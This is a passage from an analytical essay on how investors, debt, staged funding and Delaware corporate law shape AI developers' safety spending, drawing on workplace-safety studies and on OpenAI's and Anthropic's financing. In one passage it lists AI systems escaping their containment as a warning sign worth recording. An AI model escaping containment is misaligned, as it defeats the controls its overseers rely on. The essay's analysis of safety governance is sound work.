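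The result applies best to companies whose listing depended on market conditions, and Anthropic, which raised far more than any of them could have, may not be one. Even so, of these studies, this one should most worry people who care about alignment research, which also depends on a few skilled people whose ideas may take years to produce results. The departures suggest that a listing can harm such work even if no shareholder asks for a cut, perhaps because it makes some staff rich enough to leave. A developer can hire replacements, but so few people do alignment research that it cannot buy the work from outside as easily as a drug company buys a patent.

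### Debt, cash and busy periods

Workplaces also become less safe when companies are short of money. In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) found that injury rates at American companies rose with debt and after unexpected falls in cash flow, and fell when companies received unexpected cash. The researchers used several methods to rule out other explanations, such as poor management causing both the debt and the injuries.

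They also found that companies with more injuries were worth less. They estimated that one fewer injury a year per hundred workers was associated with a rise of about 1.6% in a typical company's value. If injuries cause the lower value, companies that are short of cash cut safety spending that would have paid for itself. But injuries may partly reflect bad management, which would lead investors to value the company less anyway.

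Lenders can also use their legal powers to demand cost cuts. A loan usually has covenants, which are conditions such as a minimum level of profit, and a lender gains influence over a company that breaks one. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023), a working paper, finds that safety for rank-and-file employees worsened after companies broke covenants, and attributes this to lenders' pressure to cut costs. This is some of the most direct evidence that financiers with contractual powers can make a workplace more dangerous. Its main weakness is that companies that break covenants are already in trouble, and might have made the same cuts without pressure from lenders.

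Plenty of money does not guarantee safety, however. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) studied American metal mines as world prices rose and fell. A single mine has little influence over world prices, so the price changes are close to a natural experiment. Injury rates and breaches of safety rules increased substantially when prices rose, but injuries fell when a shock gave a mine more cash without making its output more valuable.

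When prices rose, each hour a mine spent on precautions instead of digging meant more lost revenue, and this outweighed the benefit of having more money. After its listing, Anthropic has a great deal of cash and more demand than it can supply. The mining study is a reason to doubt that cash alone will protect its safety work, especially its willingness to delay a release, because a delay loses the most revenue when customers are waiting.

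### New owners of factories, reactors and nursing homes

*Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) found that workplaces became safer after private equity firms bought listed American companies. These firms buy whole companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and plan to sell them within a few years, so they should be among the worst owners for safety if impatient investors always harmed it.

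A study of buyouts between 1997 and 2007 matched each acquired workplace with up to five others of similar size in the same industry, and compared injuries in the four years before and after the purchase. Annual injuries fell by 0.74 to 1.00 per hundred employees relative to the comparison group, or 11% to 15% of the earlier rate. The decline appeared in the second year and lasted at least until the fourth. It was about as large as the increase Caskey and Ozel found at companies that only just met their forecasts.

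Surprise inspections by OSHA also became 22% to 29% less likely to find a serious violation, which would be hard to explain if the new owners had only discouraged staff from reporting injuries. Executives told the researchers that the new owners collected more information, monitored the business more closely and, in some cases, set out to reduce injuries.

Relief from stock market pressure may also have helped. Injuries fell more at companies that many analysts had followed and at those whose shareholders had traded frequently. Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2018) gave this explanation more weight in an earlier draft, partly because they found no fall in injuries after buyouts of companies that were already private. By 2020 they called any such conclusion speculative. Injuries fell less after buyouts with more debt, which fits the earlier evidence on financing.

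Private equity firms choose what they buy, so they may have picked companies that were about to improve. Among the companies they bought, those whose injury rates fell most were more likely to return to the stock market, usually the most profitable way for a private equity firm to sell. Even so, this counts against the simple view that investors who plan to sell will neglect safety. Good management could explain both the fall in injuries and the return to the market, but the result also fits the earlier model, in which owners who plan to sell still pay for safety that buyers can see.

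Nuclear power is a closer parallel to AI because the worst accident would be rare and would mostly harm outsiders. From the late 1990s, price-regulated utilities sold about half of American commercial reactors to independent power companies, and some policymakers feared that the buyers would ignore safety. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared changes at the reactors that were sold with changes at those that were not. She found that safety improved after the sales and that the reactors generated more electricity. In a summary for a London School of Economics blog, Hausman (2014) made the more cautious claim that safety was no worse.

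The likely reason is that an independent power company earns nothing from a reactor that has shut down, so it gains a lot from preventing the faults that cause shutdowns. The study's main weakness is that no American reactor melted down in these years, so Hausman had to use more common events and measures of safety, which an owner could improve while neglecting a rarer danger. Federal inspectors also supervised every reactor before and after its sale. The study therefore supports profit-seeking ownership under strict regulation more than it supports profit-seeking ownership alone.

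In nursing homes, private equity had the opposite effect. In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2024) used records of individual American patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. Homes owned by private equity firms took in healthier patients, so a simple comparison of death rates would have made those homes look better than they were. After correcting for which patients went to which homes, Gupta and colleagues estimated that private equity ownership raised mortality by 11%. Nurse staffing, measures of patients' well-being and compliance with care standards all declined.

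The correction relies on patients who could plausibly have chosen a different home, so the 11% may not apply to all patients. *Does private equity investment in healthcare benefit patients?*, a 2021 version of the same research, put the effect at 10%, so the estimate changed little between versions.

The same kind of owner made factories safer and nursing homes more dangerous. My best guess is that failures cost the owner more in factories, though the studies differ in many other ways. When a factory worker is injured, the owner pays compensation, loses production and may be fined. A frail nursing home resident often can't judge the care or move elsewhere, and the government pays much of the bill whether the care is good or bad. If this is right, profit-seeking owners improve safety when a failure costs them money, and may cut it when others bear most of the loss.

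AI developers face both kinds of problem. An unreliable model is like a reactor that keeps shutting down, while one that helps a stranger build a weapon is more like poor care in a nursing home. Private equity firms also usually take full control of a company, while most investors in AI developers own small or non-voting stakes, so they could not impose such cuts or make such improvements as easily.

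### Companies owned by foundations

Foundations might protect outsiders more reliably than ordinary owners do. Under foundation ownership, a nonprofit foundation or charitable trust controls a business. This is common in Denmark, where foundations hold most of the votes in the drugmaker Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg. A founder typically gives the controlling shares to the foundation permanently. Under its charter, the foundation's board must look after the company and give some of the profits to charity.

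In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, and colleagues found that foundation-owned Danish companies changed owners and managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than other Danish companies. In an earlier study of companies listed in Copenhagen, *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (2004), Thomsen and Caspar Rose found no sign that foundation ownership led to worse financial results. A company can apparently compete for decades without profit-seeking owners in control.

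It is much harder to tell whether foundations cause companies to last. Suppose half of 100 companies are strong, with a 60% chance of surviving 40 years, and half are weak, with a 10% chance. Founders give 20 of the strong companies to foundations and none of the weak ones. After 40 years, 60% of the foundation-owned companies will have survived, against 29% of the others, even if the foundations did nothing to help. Founders probably do prefer to give foundations healthy companies. A study that starts from today's foundations will also miss some whose companies failed.

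Researchers can compare companies of the same age, size and industry, but that accounts only for differences they can measure. A better test would need an outside event comparable to Bernstein's market swings, such as a tax change that led some founders to set up foundations when otherwise similar founders did not.

The Danish evidence is also about survival and profits, and a company could last a century while harming outsiders throughout. Lower debt is an indirect reason for some optimism, because debt is linked to injuries. But a foundation can be as commercially demanding as any other owner. In 2025, after Novo Nordisk lost ground to its American rival Eli Lilly, its foundation pressed for faster change and replaced the chair and six other directors.

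### Three protections that met resistance

The online marketplace Etsy had little formal protection from investor pressure, as no trust or founder held a controlling vote. It listed in 2015 as a certified B Corporation, a label that the nonprofit B Lab gives to companies meeting its social and environmental standards. In 2017, with Etsy's share price well below its early peak, the investment firm black-and-white Capital criticised the company's spending and urged it to consider a sale. The private equity firm TPG also bought a stake.

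Etsy's board replaced the chief executive that May, and the company cut more than a fifth of its staff within weeks. It also closed the team that worked on its social values. Etsy let its certification lapse rather than become a public benefit corporation, which it would have had to do to stay certified. The share price then rose strongly.

Etsy kept part of its mission under investor pressure, and in 2019 it began paying to offset the carbon emissions from all its deliveries. The company had been losing money, and some of the cuts were probably overdue. But it lost the group of people whose job was to argue for the mission inside the company. An AI developer could lose its safety team the same way if only management's goodwill protected it, and customers might not notice for years.

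When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed by contract that an independent board would have primary responsibility for the social mission. Unilever controlled finance and operations and appointed the chief executive.

The arrangement lasted two decades before facing a serious test. In 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory. Unilever sold the Israeli business to a local licensee, who kept the sales going. Ben & Jerry's board sued, but in August 2022 a federal judge refused to suspend the deal because the board had not shown that the sale would cause irreparable harm. The two sides settled that December.

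Ben & Jerry's board sued Unilever again in November 2024, accusing it of blocking the board's public statements about Gaza. The board later accused Unilever of removing Ben & Jerry's chief executive for supporting the brand's activism. Unilever spun off its ice-cream business in December 2025 as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. That month Magnum introduced a nine-year limit on membership of the Ben & Jerry's board, which forced out its chair, Anuradha Mittal.

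The board was weak because it was responsible for the mission but did not control the money, staff or assets. It could object to what Unilever did, but had to persuade a court to undo it. An AI developer's safety committee would be in much the same position if it could advise against a release but not stop it. It might be worse off, since nobody can recall a model whose weights are already public, while a court can sometimes reverse a sale.

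Hershey, the chocolate maker, had much stronger protection because a trust that supports a school for children in need held about 77% of the votes. In 2002 the trustees themselves decided to sell. More than half of the trust's wealth was in Hershey, and standard financial advice would have been to diversify. Wrigley, the chewing-gum company, offered $12.5 billion.

Residents of Hershey, Pennsylvania, feared for the town's jobs. The state's attorney general, who supervises charities and was running for governor, asked a court to intervene. A judge temporarily blocked the sale in September, and the trustees voted 10 to 7 to abandon it. Pennsylvania then passed a law requiring such trustees to consider the effect on the community before giving up control.

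Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff (2008), in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, estimated that stopping the sale destroyed about $2.7 billion of shareholder value. They argue that it also hurt the school's children by leaving the trust poorly diversified. So although the intervention certainly served the town, which was not the trust's beneficiary, it is far from clear that it served the trust's purpose.

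The Hershey trustees had their own good reasons to sell, without pressure from investors. A trust for AI safety could also have good reasons to give up control, such as raising money for its other work. Its founders would need to put in writing whether the trustees may ever do so, and decide who could sue them. Pennsylvania's attorney general had the power to sue the Hershey trustees and, with an election to contest, a political reason to use it. Trustees of an AI developer might not be watched so closely.

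### Counting disasters that have not happened

The average workplace in the buyout study had 448 employees and about 30 injuries a year. With thousands of workplaces, researchers can quite easily detect a 15% change in injuries. Suppose one set of investors leaves an AI developer with a 0.5% chance of disaster each year, and another leaves it with a 1% chance. If researchers watched five developers under each set of investors for ten years, they would have a 78% chance of seeing no disaster under the first set and a 61% chance under the second. They probably couldn't tell from the number of disasters that the second set of investors had doubled the risk.

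Researchers will therefore have to study more frequent warning signs, as Hausman did. For AI, these could include systems escaping their containment, attempted thefts of models, and tests that developers shortened or skipped. Records of these events would be useful only if developers reported them honestly and the events predicted the larger danger.

The explosion that killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in March 2005 shows why the second condition matters. An independent panel chaired by the former US secretary of state James Baker reported in 2007 that BP had taken its falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that its refineries were safe. BP had neglected the work of preventing explosions, which is different from preventing slips and falls. The US Chemical Safety Board found that managers' cost-cutting had weakened the refinery's defences against a major accident.

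So even the encouraging results on factories need some caution when applied to AI. Investors who push a developer to reduce everyday failures may do real good for its customers. But the investors may also come to believe, as BP's managers did, that the same work has dealt with the catastrophic risks.

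## Withdrawal rights and staged funding

An investor with no vote can still put pressure on a developer by taking money out or by not putting it in. The table lists six ways to do this. Some are rights that investors negotiate in advance, and others need no contract.

| | Trigger | Who holds it | What the company must do | Effect even if nobody uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redemption right | A date or event, such as no listing after five years | Investors in that class of shares | Buy the shares back | Managers save cash and chase the event that cancels the right |
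| Conversion to debt | Missing a condition by a deadline | Investors in that round | Pay interest and repay the loan | New investors hesitate until the deadline has passed |
| Staged funding | A condition attached to each payment | An investor that has promised more | Meet the condition or find the money elsewhere | Managers plan around the condition |
| Withheld computing credits | A dispute, or a limit in the supply contract | A cloud company | Buy computing power elsewhere or use less | The developer avoids quarrels with its supplier |
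| Refusal to join the next round | The investor's own choice | Any existing investor, especially a large one | Persuade others to invest | Managers consider what the investor will accept before they act |
| Sale of shares | The investor's own choice | Any shareholder free to sell | Nothing directly | Managers fear a lower price, which would make new capital dearer and staff poorer |

How much withdrawal rights and staged funding threaten safety spending depends largely on what triggers them. Delaying a model costs a developer nothing extra if the trigger is a deadline for changing its legal structure, but the same delay is more expensive if the trigger is a revenue target or a technical milestone.

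### When a company cannot pay its investors back

Delaware law limits redemption rights, which investors could use to demand a huge sum at the worst possible moment. In 2000, funds advised by SV Investment Partners put $26.6 million into ThoughtWorks, a software consultancy that expected to list within a year or two. The funds wanted the right to ask for their money back if it didn't. ThoughtWorks proposed letting them do so after seven years, the funds wanted four, and they settled on five. ThoughtWorks would then have to buy back the shares out of "funds legally available".

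The dotcom crash ended the company's hopes of going public. By 2005 it owed its investors about $43 million, because the shares earned 9% a year. Its bank approached 45 lenders, and the largest offer was $20 million. From 2006 the board met every quarter to work out what the company could safely pay, which came to $4.1 million over four years. By April 2010 it owed $66.9 million.

The funds sued. Their expert calculated that ThoughtWorks had a surplus of at least $68 million, the amount by which its assets exceeded its debts plus the face value of its shares. The judge, Laster (2010), ruled for the company in *SV Investment Partners, LLC, et al. v. Thoughtworks, Inc*. He reasoned that a company can have a large surplus on its balance sheet and no cash, and that it may not buy back shares if doing so would leave it unable to pay its debts. He would have overruled the board only if it had acted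 in bad faith, relied on unreliable methods and data, or made a judgment so far off that it amounted to fraud. Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the result in 2011 but, according to Richards, Layton & Finger's *SV Investment Partners, LLC v. ThoughtWorks, Inc*, left open whether "funds legally available" means the same as surplus.

An AI developer in trouble could therefore refuse to hand over all its cash, and its board would have wide discretion over how much to keep. But the rule exists to protect creditors. A board could easily argue that the company would fail without chips and salaries, but would struggle to argue this about a research programme that might produce results in five years. ThoughtWorks also still owed the money, so its investors had a claim on spare cash in every later quarter. The rule also doesn't help a developer that has plenty of cash.

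ThoughtWorks' charter let the board set aside working capital before paying investors, but an earlier judgment limited that power to a single financial year. A developer could negotiate a permanent version of it that covered its safety budget.

Converting the stake to debt removes much of this protection. Under the cases Laster cites, an investor with a redemption right ranks behind every creditor. Once the stake becomes a loan, the investor is a creditor and can sue for the whole sum when it falls due. The repayment date then matters a great deal, because managers may worry less about a loan due in ten years than about a redemption right that starts next month.

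### OpenAI's October 2024 round

OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, at a valuation of $157 billion, by selling convertible notes. The notes would become shares only if OpenAI became a for-profit company outside its nonprofit board's control and removed the cap on investors' returns, according to Reuters' *OpenAI closes $6.6 billion funding haul with investment from Microsoft and Nvidia* (2024).

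The contract is not public, and reports differ on what would have happened if OpenAI had not restructured within two years. Reuters' sources said investors could take their money back or renegotiate the valuation. Axios' *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in largest VC round ever* (2024) mentions only the right to ask for the money back. The Peak's *OpenAI closes record funding round* relays a New York Times report that the investment would turn into debt. Before the deal closed, Hu and Cai, in *OpenAI's stunning $150 billion valuation hinges upending corporate structure, sources say*, had described only a renegotiation, probably at a lower valuation. These could be partial accounts of the same terms, since a note that never converts is a debt. But they imply different things about how quickly OpenAI would have needed the cash.

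Repaying $6.6 billion at once would have strained OpenAI's finances. With a new $4 billion credit line, it had a little over $10 billion available, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI secures $4 billion loan on top of $6.6 billion funding round*. It then made an operating loss of $20.9 billion in 2025. A lower valuation would instead have reduced the stakes of staff and earlier investors, because $6.6 billion buys 4.2% of the company at a $157 billion valuation and 8.4% at half that.

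Within months, though, investors had little reason to want their money back. In March 2025 SoftBank agreed to invest at a valuation of $260 billion before counting the new money. The 4.2% stake bought with the $6.6 billion was then worth about $10.9 billion, so investors who withdrew their money would have given up about two fifths of their stake's value. A right to withdraw is worth using mainly when the company's value has fallen, which is also when the company can least afford to repay investors.

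Outsiders could also have triggered the right. Elon Musk, a co-founder who left OpenAI in 2018, sued to stop the restructuring. A judge refused to halt it while the case went on, but *What the headlines miss about the latest decision* says the ruling could still hinder meeting the October 2026 deadline. Anyone who can delay an event investors are waiting for gains some power over the company, whatever they think about safety.

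In May 2025 OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would keep control after all. According to O'Brien and Beaty (2025), Altman said the new plan was "well over the bar" for raising money and that he was happy to do without investors who did not care about the mission. OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025 (SiliconANGLE, *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake*, 2025), about a year before the deadline.

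If Reuters described the original condition correctly, the investors settled for less than they had negotiated. They got ordinary shares without a cap on returns, but the nonprofit stayed in charge. That suggests they cared more about returns than about who appoints the directors. They may also have had no better option, because the attorneys general of California and Delaware were examining the plan.

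### SoftBank's instalments

The terms of the next round are clearer because SoftBank published them. SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) set out a payment of $10 billion in April 2025 and another of up to $30 billion in December. The December payment would shrink to $10 billion unless OpenAI changed its "economic waterfall" by the end of the year, or in some circumstances by early 2026. A waterfall sets the order in which a company pays its groups of investors and any limit on what each group receives. SoftBank planned for other investors to provide up to $10 billion of the total, so it expected to put in up to $30 billion itself.

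The $20 billion at stake was nearly as large as OpenAI's 2025 operating loss, which Quartz (2026) takes from leaked audited accounts. PYMNTS reported that roughly $19 billion depended on the restructuring and that part of it might turn from equity into debt. OpenAI could have looked for other investors to fill the gap, according to Fortune's *OpenAI finalizes $40 billion funding at $300 billion value* (2025), but they would have wanted to know why SoftBank was holding back.

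SoftBank's published condition covered how OpenAI divided its profits but not who controlled it. That helps explain why SoftBank could back the May 2025 plan within days, as NBC DFW reported. SoftBank made its final payment of $22.5 billion on 26 December 2025, according to its *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025). With the $7.5 billion it paid in April and $11.0 billion from other investors, the round came to $41.0 billion.

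It is hard to tell how much this condition changed OpenAI's behaviour, since OpenAI already wanted to restructure. SoftBank's published terms would not have penalised OpenAI for delaying a model or spending more on safety. Neither set of terms existed in May 2024, when Jan Leike, a leader of OpenAI's safety research, left complaining that safety had taken second place to products, according to Time.

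In February 2026 SoftBank promised OpenAI another $30 billion, in three equal payments in April, July and October. The payments were subject only to customary closing conditions, according to SoftBank's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026). They carried a different risk, because SoftBank was borrowing to make them and might be unable to pay even if it was happy with OpenAI. SoftBank's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026) disclosed that it borrowed all of July's $10 billion.

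Amazon's commitment to OpenAI is more worrying for safety, because $35 billion of it depends on a stock market listing or a technological milestone. Suppose OpenAI delayed by six months the model that would reach the milestone, and borrowed the $35 billion in the meantime at 8.5%, roughly the yield thezvi gives for Anthropic's junior debt. OpenAI would pay about $1.5 billion in interest, on top of the lost sales.

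OpenAI has nevertheless delayed its listing into 2027. If Altman is right that safety concerns caused the delay, the prospect of Amazon's $35 billion did not prevent it. The money OpenAI had already received from SoftBank and others must have made waiting easier.

Some conditional funding puts hardly any pressure on a company. In OpenAI's October 2024 funding round, the venture firm Thrive Capital negotiated an option to invest another $1 billion at the same valuation if OpenAI reached a revenue goal. If OpenAI missed the goal, Thrive would lose the chance to buy more shares at the old price, which would matter little to OpenAI if its value was rising.

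### Microsoft's computing credits

Microsoft invested in OpenAI in three stages: $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023 (Quartz, 2026). Albergotti (2023) reported that only a fraction of the $10 billion had reached OpenAI by November 2023, and that a significant part of it was due in instalments of cloud computing. He concluded that this gave Microsoft significant leverage.

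A developer can replace a financial investor's money with anyone else's, but if it loses its only cloud supplier, it has to find tens of thousands of specialised chips in existing data centres. Microsoft's credits covered much of the cost of training new models, while OpenAI paid mostly in cash to run models for customers, according to a TechCrunch report cited in The Decoder's *Leaked finances hint that OpenAI's inference may be swallowing its revenue*. Withholding credits would therefore have slowed new models before it interrupted existing products. OpenAI would also have had fewer chips to divide between training, customers and safety research, and the safety researchers might well have lost out, even if some people worried about AI welcomed the slower training.

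Depriving OpenAI of chips would have hurt Microsoft's own products too. Microsoft relied on OpenAI for much of its core technology and had diverted scarce computing power from its own AI teams. In court in 2026, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, described "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI", according to GeekWire.

### November 2023

OpenAI's structure at the time was supposed to give investors no power over its largest decisions. A nonprofit board controlled the business, and its directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders. Microsoft had no board seat and no vote.

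On Friday 17 November, the board dismissed Altman as chief executive. It said in a statement that he had not been consistently candid with the directors, but gave no examples. Brockman, whom the board removed as its chair, resigned the same day. Nadella had no advance notice and learned of the decision when someone pulled him out of a meeting, according to The Wealth Advisor's *Microsoft CEO says he was never given clarity why Altman was fired*.

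Over the weekend, Microsoft and several venture investors pressed for Altman's return. Thrive was preparing to lead a purchase of shares from OpenAI's staff at a valuation of about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. Even without a redemption right, Thrive could worry the staff, because many of them stood to lose a large payment if it decided not to buy.

Talks between Altman and the board failed on Sunday, and the board appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video service Twitch, as interim chief executive. Nadella then announced that Altman and Brockman would run a new AI research group at Microsoft. On Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow the two men to Microsoft unless the board resigned. The signers included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman.

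Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Courthouse News reports that three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board, and that a jury later saw messages between Nadella and Altman about possible replacements. After Nadella testified, a lawyer for Musk claimed that Nadella had personally vetted and approved the new directors, according to California Insider's *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership With OpenAI*. The lawyer was arguing a case against both OpenAI and Microsoft, so "approved" may be too strong. But Microsoft was at least discussing the membership of a board over which it had no formal rights.

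Investors clearly had power that weekend, but it is much less clear that they used it against safety. The board never said it dismissed Altman over safety spending or a particular release, and Shear said publicly that the board did not remove him over any specific disagreement about safety. Testimony in 2026 pointed mostly to distrust of Altman. Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns over Altman's leadership for about a year, and Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, said that Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

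The investors' efforts to bring Altman back give little evidence about their views on safety. An investor indifferent to safety would have wanted him back because the staff were threatening to leave, and OpenAI would have been worth little without them. An investor who strongly favoured safety but thought the board had handled the dismissal badly would also have wanted him back. The investors' behaviour is better evidence that they will act together quickly when they think a board is about to destroy their investment.

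The staff probably mattered more than the investors. If they had stayed, the board might have held out, doubting that Microsoft would cut off OpenAI and damage its own products. The staff could have left even without Microsoft's involvement. Nadella feared that Altman's team might join a rival such as Google or start a competitor, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Nadella's Courtroom Defense Highlights Microsoft's Deep Stake in OpenAI* (2026). Microsoft's offer of jobs and access to chips, however, made leaving far less risky. The pending share sale also gave staff a financial reason to want Altman back, and nobody can separate that from loyalty to him or anger at the board.

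The board weakened its position by not explaining itself. Nadella testified that he never got a full explanation, and called the affair "sort of an amateur city", according to The American Bazaar. If the directors had shown staff their evidence on the first day, they might have kept enough of them to hold out, or they might have lost anyway. Because they didn't, November 2023 is a poor test of whether a well-prepared board could dismiss a chief executive over safety against investors' wishes. It does show that a legal right to do so may be of little use without the support of key staff and a second source of computing power.

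### Refusing to pay for the next round

Altman's return did not restore Microsoft's confidence. He had asked Nadella for billions of dollars more that autumn. Nadella seemed open at first but changed his mind after the dismissal, according to New York Times reporting relayed in The Decoder's *Microsoft reconsidered OpenAI investment strategy after Altman's brief ouster*. Microsoft joined the October 2024 round, but OpenAI turned to SoftBank and others for most of its later expansion. The two companies had grown less close, according to Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025).

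An investor who refuses to invest can thus lose influence, because a developer that finds other backers has less reason to meet that investor's demands. Musk had a similar experience at OpenAI several years earlier. He withheld a pledged $1 billion while insisting on control, according to the investor Vinod Khosla (Fortune, 2026). Altman looked for other funders, and Khosla invested $50 million. Khosla profits from OpenAI's success and spoke while Musk was suing the company, so his account is hardly neutral. If it is right, Musk's attempt to gain control through a donation helped push OpenAI towards investors who expected a return.

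### Anthropic's instalments and its cash

Time reports that during the weekend of Altman's dismissal, investors and customers asked Anthropic whether the same thing could happen there. Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told them it could not. Investors evidently thought a board that could suddenly remove a chief executive put their money at risk, even at a company that advertised its concern for safety.

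Anthropic was less able to resist them then than it is now. Amazon had lent it $1.25 billion in September 2023 and had until early 2024 to decide whether to lend another $2.75 billion, which it did in March. Google had also promised $2 billion that autumn, with only $500 million of it up front. Both companies supplied Anthropic with computing power, so it could have lost chips as well as money in a serious quarrel with either.

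By thezvi's figures, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion in total by 30 June 2026 and still held $131.7 billion of it. Amazon's $2.75 billion would have been about 2% of Anthropic's reserves. If an investor threatened to withhold a payment of that size today, Anthropic would probably refuse the investor's demands, and it has even more cash since the listing.

Cash offers less protection against losing a supplier, because Anthropic cannot buy chips that nobody has installed. Anthropic has reduced this risk by ordering from several companies. Google and Amazon each account for about a quarter of the roughly $450 billion of cloud agreements in the September draft of Anthropic's prospectus. Microsoft's share is $31 billion, and two smaller providers, Nscale and Lambda, have up to $86 billion between them. Losing one of these suppliers would disrupt Anthropic's plans but leave most of its capacity,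 whereas OpenAI depended on Microsoft alone in 2023. A cloud company that stopped delivering would also lose a very large customer and, in Google's or Amazon's case, lower the value of its stake in Anthropic.

Large reserves also make it harder for investors to push for more safety. An investor could in principle release each instalment only after an outside evaluator had confirmed that a developer was keeping its safety commitments, or negotiate a redemption right that it could use if the developer dropped them. A young developer that needed the money might agree, but one with more than $100 billion in the bank could refuse and raise the money from a less demanding investor.

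## Investor control rights and what the law lets directors spend

Control rights are powers to elect directors and to vote on or veto major decisions. They let an investor influence a developer without threatening to leave, and investors often negotiate weaker rights alongside them. If an investor objects to safety spending, company law determines how far directors can ignore the objection. Delaware's law matters most because most large American companies incorporate there.

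### From information to a majority of votes

Information rights are the weakest of the investor control rights. The company agrees to send an investor its accounts and often its annual budget. An investor who sees that the safety budget has doubled can ask why, and a chief executive who wants that investor's money in the next round may trim the budget to avoid the question. The same documents could also show a cautious investor that the developer had stopped paying for outside testing, which the public might never learn.

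A board observer attends meetings but has no vote. Microsoft took an observer seat on OpenAI's board after the events of November 2023 and gave it up in July 2024, while competition regulators were examining the partnership. An observer can argue against delaying a release before the directors decide, but the directors can usually ask the observer to leave the room.

A fund with a board seat can choose a director who votes on the budget and on who runs the company, but one director among seven cannot cut anything alone. She also owes her duty to the company and all its shareholders, so she may not vote to shrink a safety team merely because the fund wants to sell its shares next year. That motive would be hard to prove, since she could nearly always give a business reason.

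The number of shares an investor needs to win a board seat depends on the voting rules. Normally, whoever holds a majority of the votes fills every seat. Some companies use cumulative voting, which lets a shareholder put all its votes behind one candidate. If there are n seats to fill, anyone with more than 1/(n+1) of the votes can be sure of one. In 2004, the auction site eBay bought 28.4% of craigslist, a classified advertising site with three directors, and needed just over 25% to choose one of them.

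A veto lets one investor block a decision that everyone else supports. If the annual budget needs an investor's consent, the investor can withhold it until managers cut safety spending. Contracts often resolve a deadlock by keeping last year's budget in force, but a developer whose models are improving quickly may need to spend far more on safety than it did last year. A veto over issuing new shares could make it harder to delay a release, because a developer that postpones a model may have to raise money to cover the lost sales.

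Founders can give an investor a veto that ends if the investor competes with the company. As a craigslist shareholder, eBay could block charter changes that would harm it, but it lost this right when it launched a competing site in the United States. An AI developer could ask for the same condition when a cloud company that also builds its own models invests in it.

A shareholder with a majority of the votes can replace the whole board and, through it, the managers. That shareholder can cut or double the safety budget, and the other shareholders can do little except complain, sue or sell.

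### How far judges defer to directors

When a shareholder sues directors for spending too much on safety, Delaware judges begin with the business judgment rule, the presumption that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. A judge who applies the rule will not overturn a decision that has any rational business purpose.

The shareholder can rebut the presumption with evidence that most of the directors who approved the decision had a personal interest in it, were not fully informed, or acted in bad faith. The directors must then prove that the decision was entirely fair, which is a much harder standard to meet.

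Most safety spending would easily survive such a lawsuit, because directors can point to customers who want reliable models or to the cost of an accident. In *eBay v. Newmark*, a 2010 Delaware judgment, the judge gave charitable gifts and higher wages as examples of spending that courts will not question if directors could rationally expect it to benefit shareholders eventually.

The same case shows where judges stop deferring. Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster, who controlled craigslist, offered most of its services free and had little interest in making more money from it. After eBay began competing with them, they made three changes in January 2008. They arranged for only one board seat to come up for election each year, so eBay could no longer be sure of winning one. They issued themselves new shares on terms that eBay declined, which reduced its stake to 24.9%. They adopted a "poison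 pill", a plan that would let the other shareholders buy stock for almost nothing if eBay bought more shares or an outsider acquired 15%. They said the pill would protect the company's public-service culture after their deaths.

According to Potter Anderson's *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*, the judge upheld the change to board elections but cancelled the pill and the share issue. He examined the pill more strictly than an ordinary business decision because directors can use such defences to protect themselves. He admired the founders' wish to serve the public, but they had accepted millions of dollars from an investor in their for-profit company and had not shown that the culture they wanted to protect made it more valuable. He wrote that the directors of such a company must promote its value for stockholders.

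An ordinary company can still spend heavily on safety under this ruling. eBay was challenging the founders' defences against it, and the judge did not order them to charge for more of their advertisements. The ruling mainly creates legal risk for directors who openly deny that their safety spending will ever help shareholders, especially if they use that argument to keep a buyer away.

Directors have even less freedom when they sell the company. In 1986, Delaware's Supreme Court ruled against the directors of the cosmetics company Revlon, who had favoured one buyer over another partly to protect holders of the company's debt. Once directors decide to sell control for cash, they must seek the best price reasonably available. Suppose one bidder offers $100 billion for an AI developer and promises to keep its safety programme, while another offers $110 billion and plans to close the programme.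 The directors could refuse to sell, but if they sold, they would struggle to justify taking the lower offer, even if they had protected the programme for years.

### What public benefit law adds

Delaware created the public benefit corporation on 1 August 2013 (Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo, 2020, *Public Benefit Corporations (DE)*). Under the Delaware Code (*Public Benefit Corporations*), the charter of such a company must name at least one specific public benefit. The directors must balance that benefit with the interests of shareholders and affected people, but the statute sets no weights and no minimum spending.

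A director meets this duty if the decision is informed, free of personal conflict and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Few real decisions would fail that test. A board could spend a fifth or a hundredth of the company's revenue on safety and satisfy the law, provided it had considered the decision properly.

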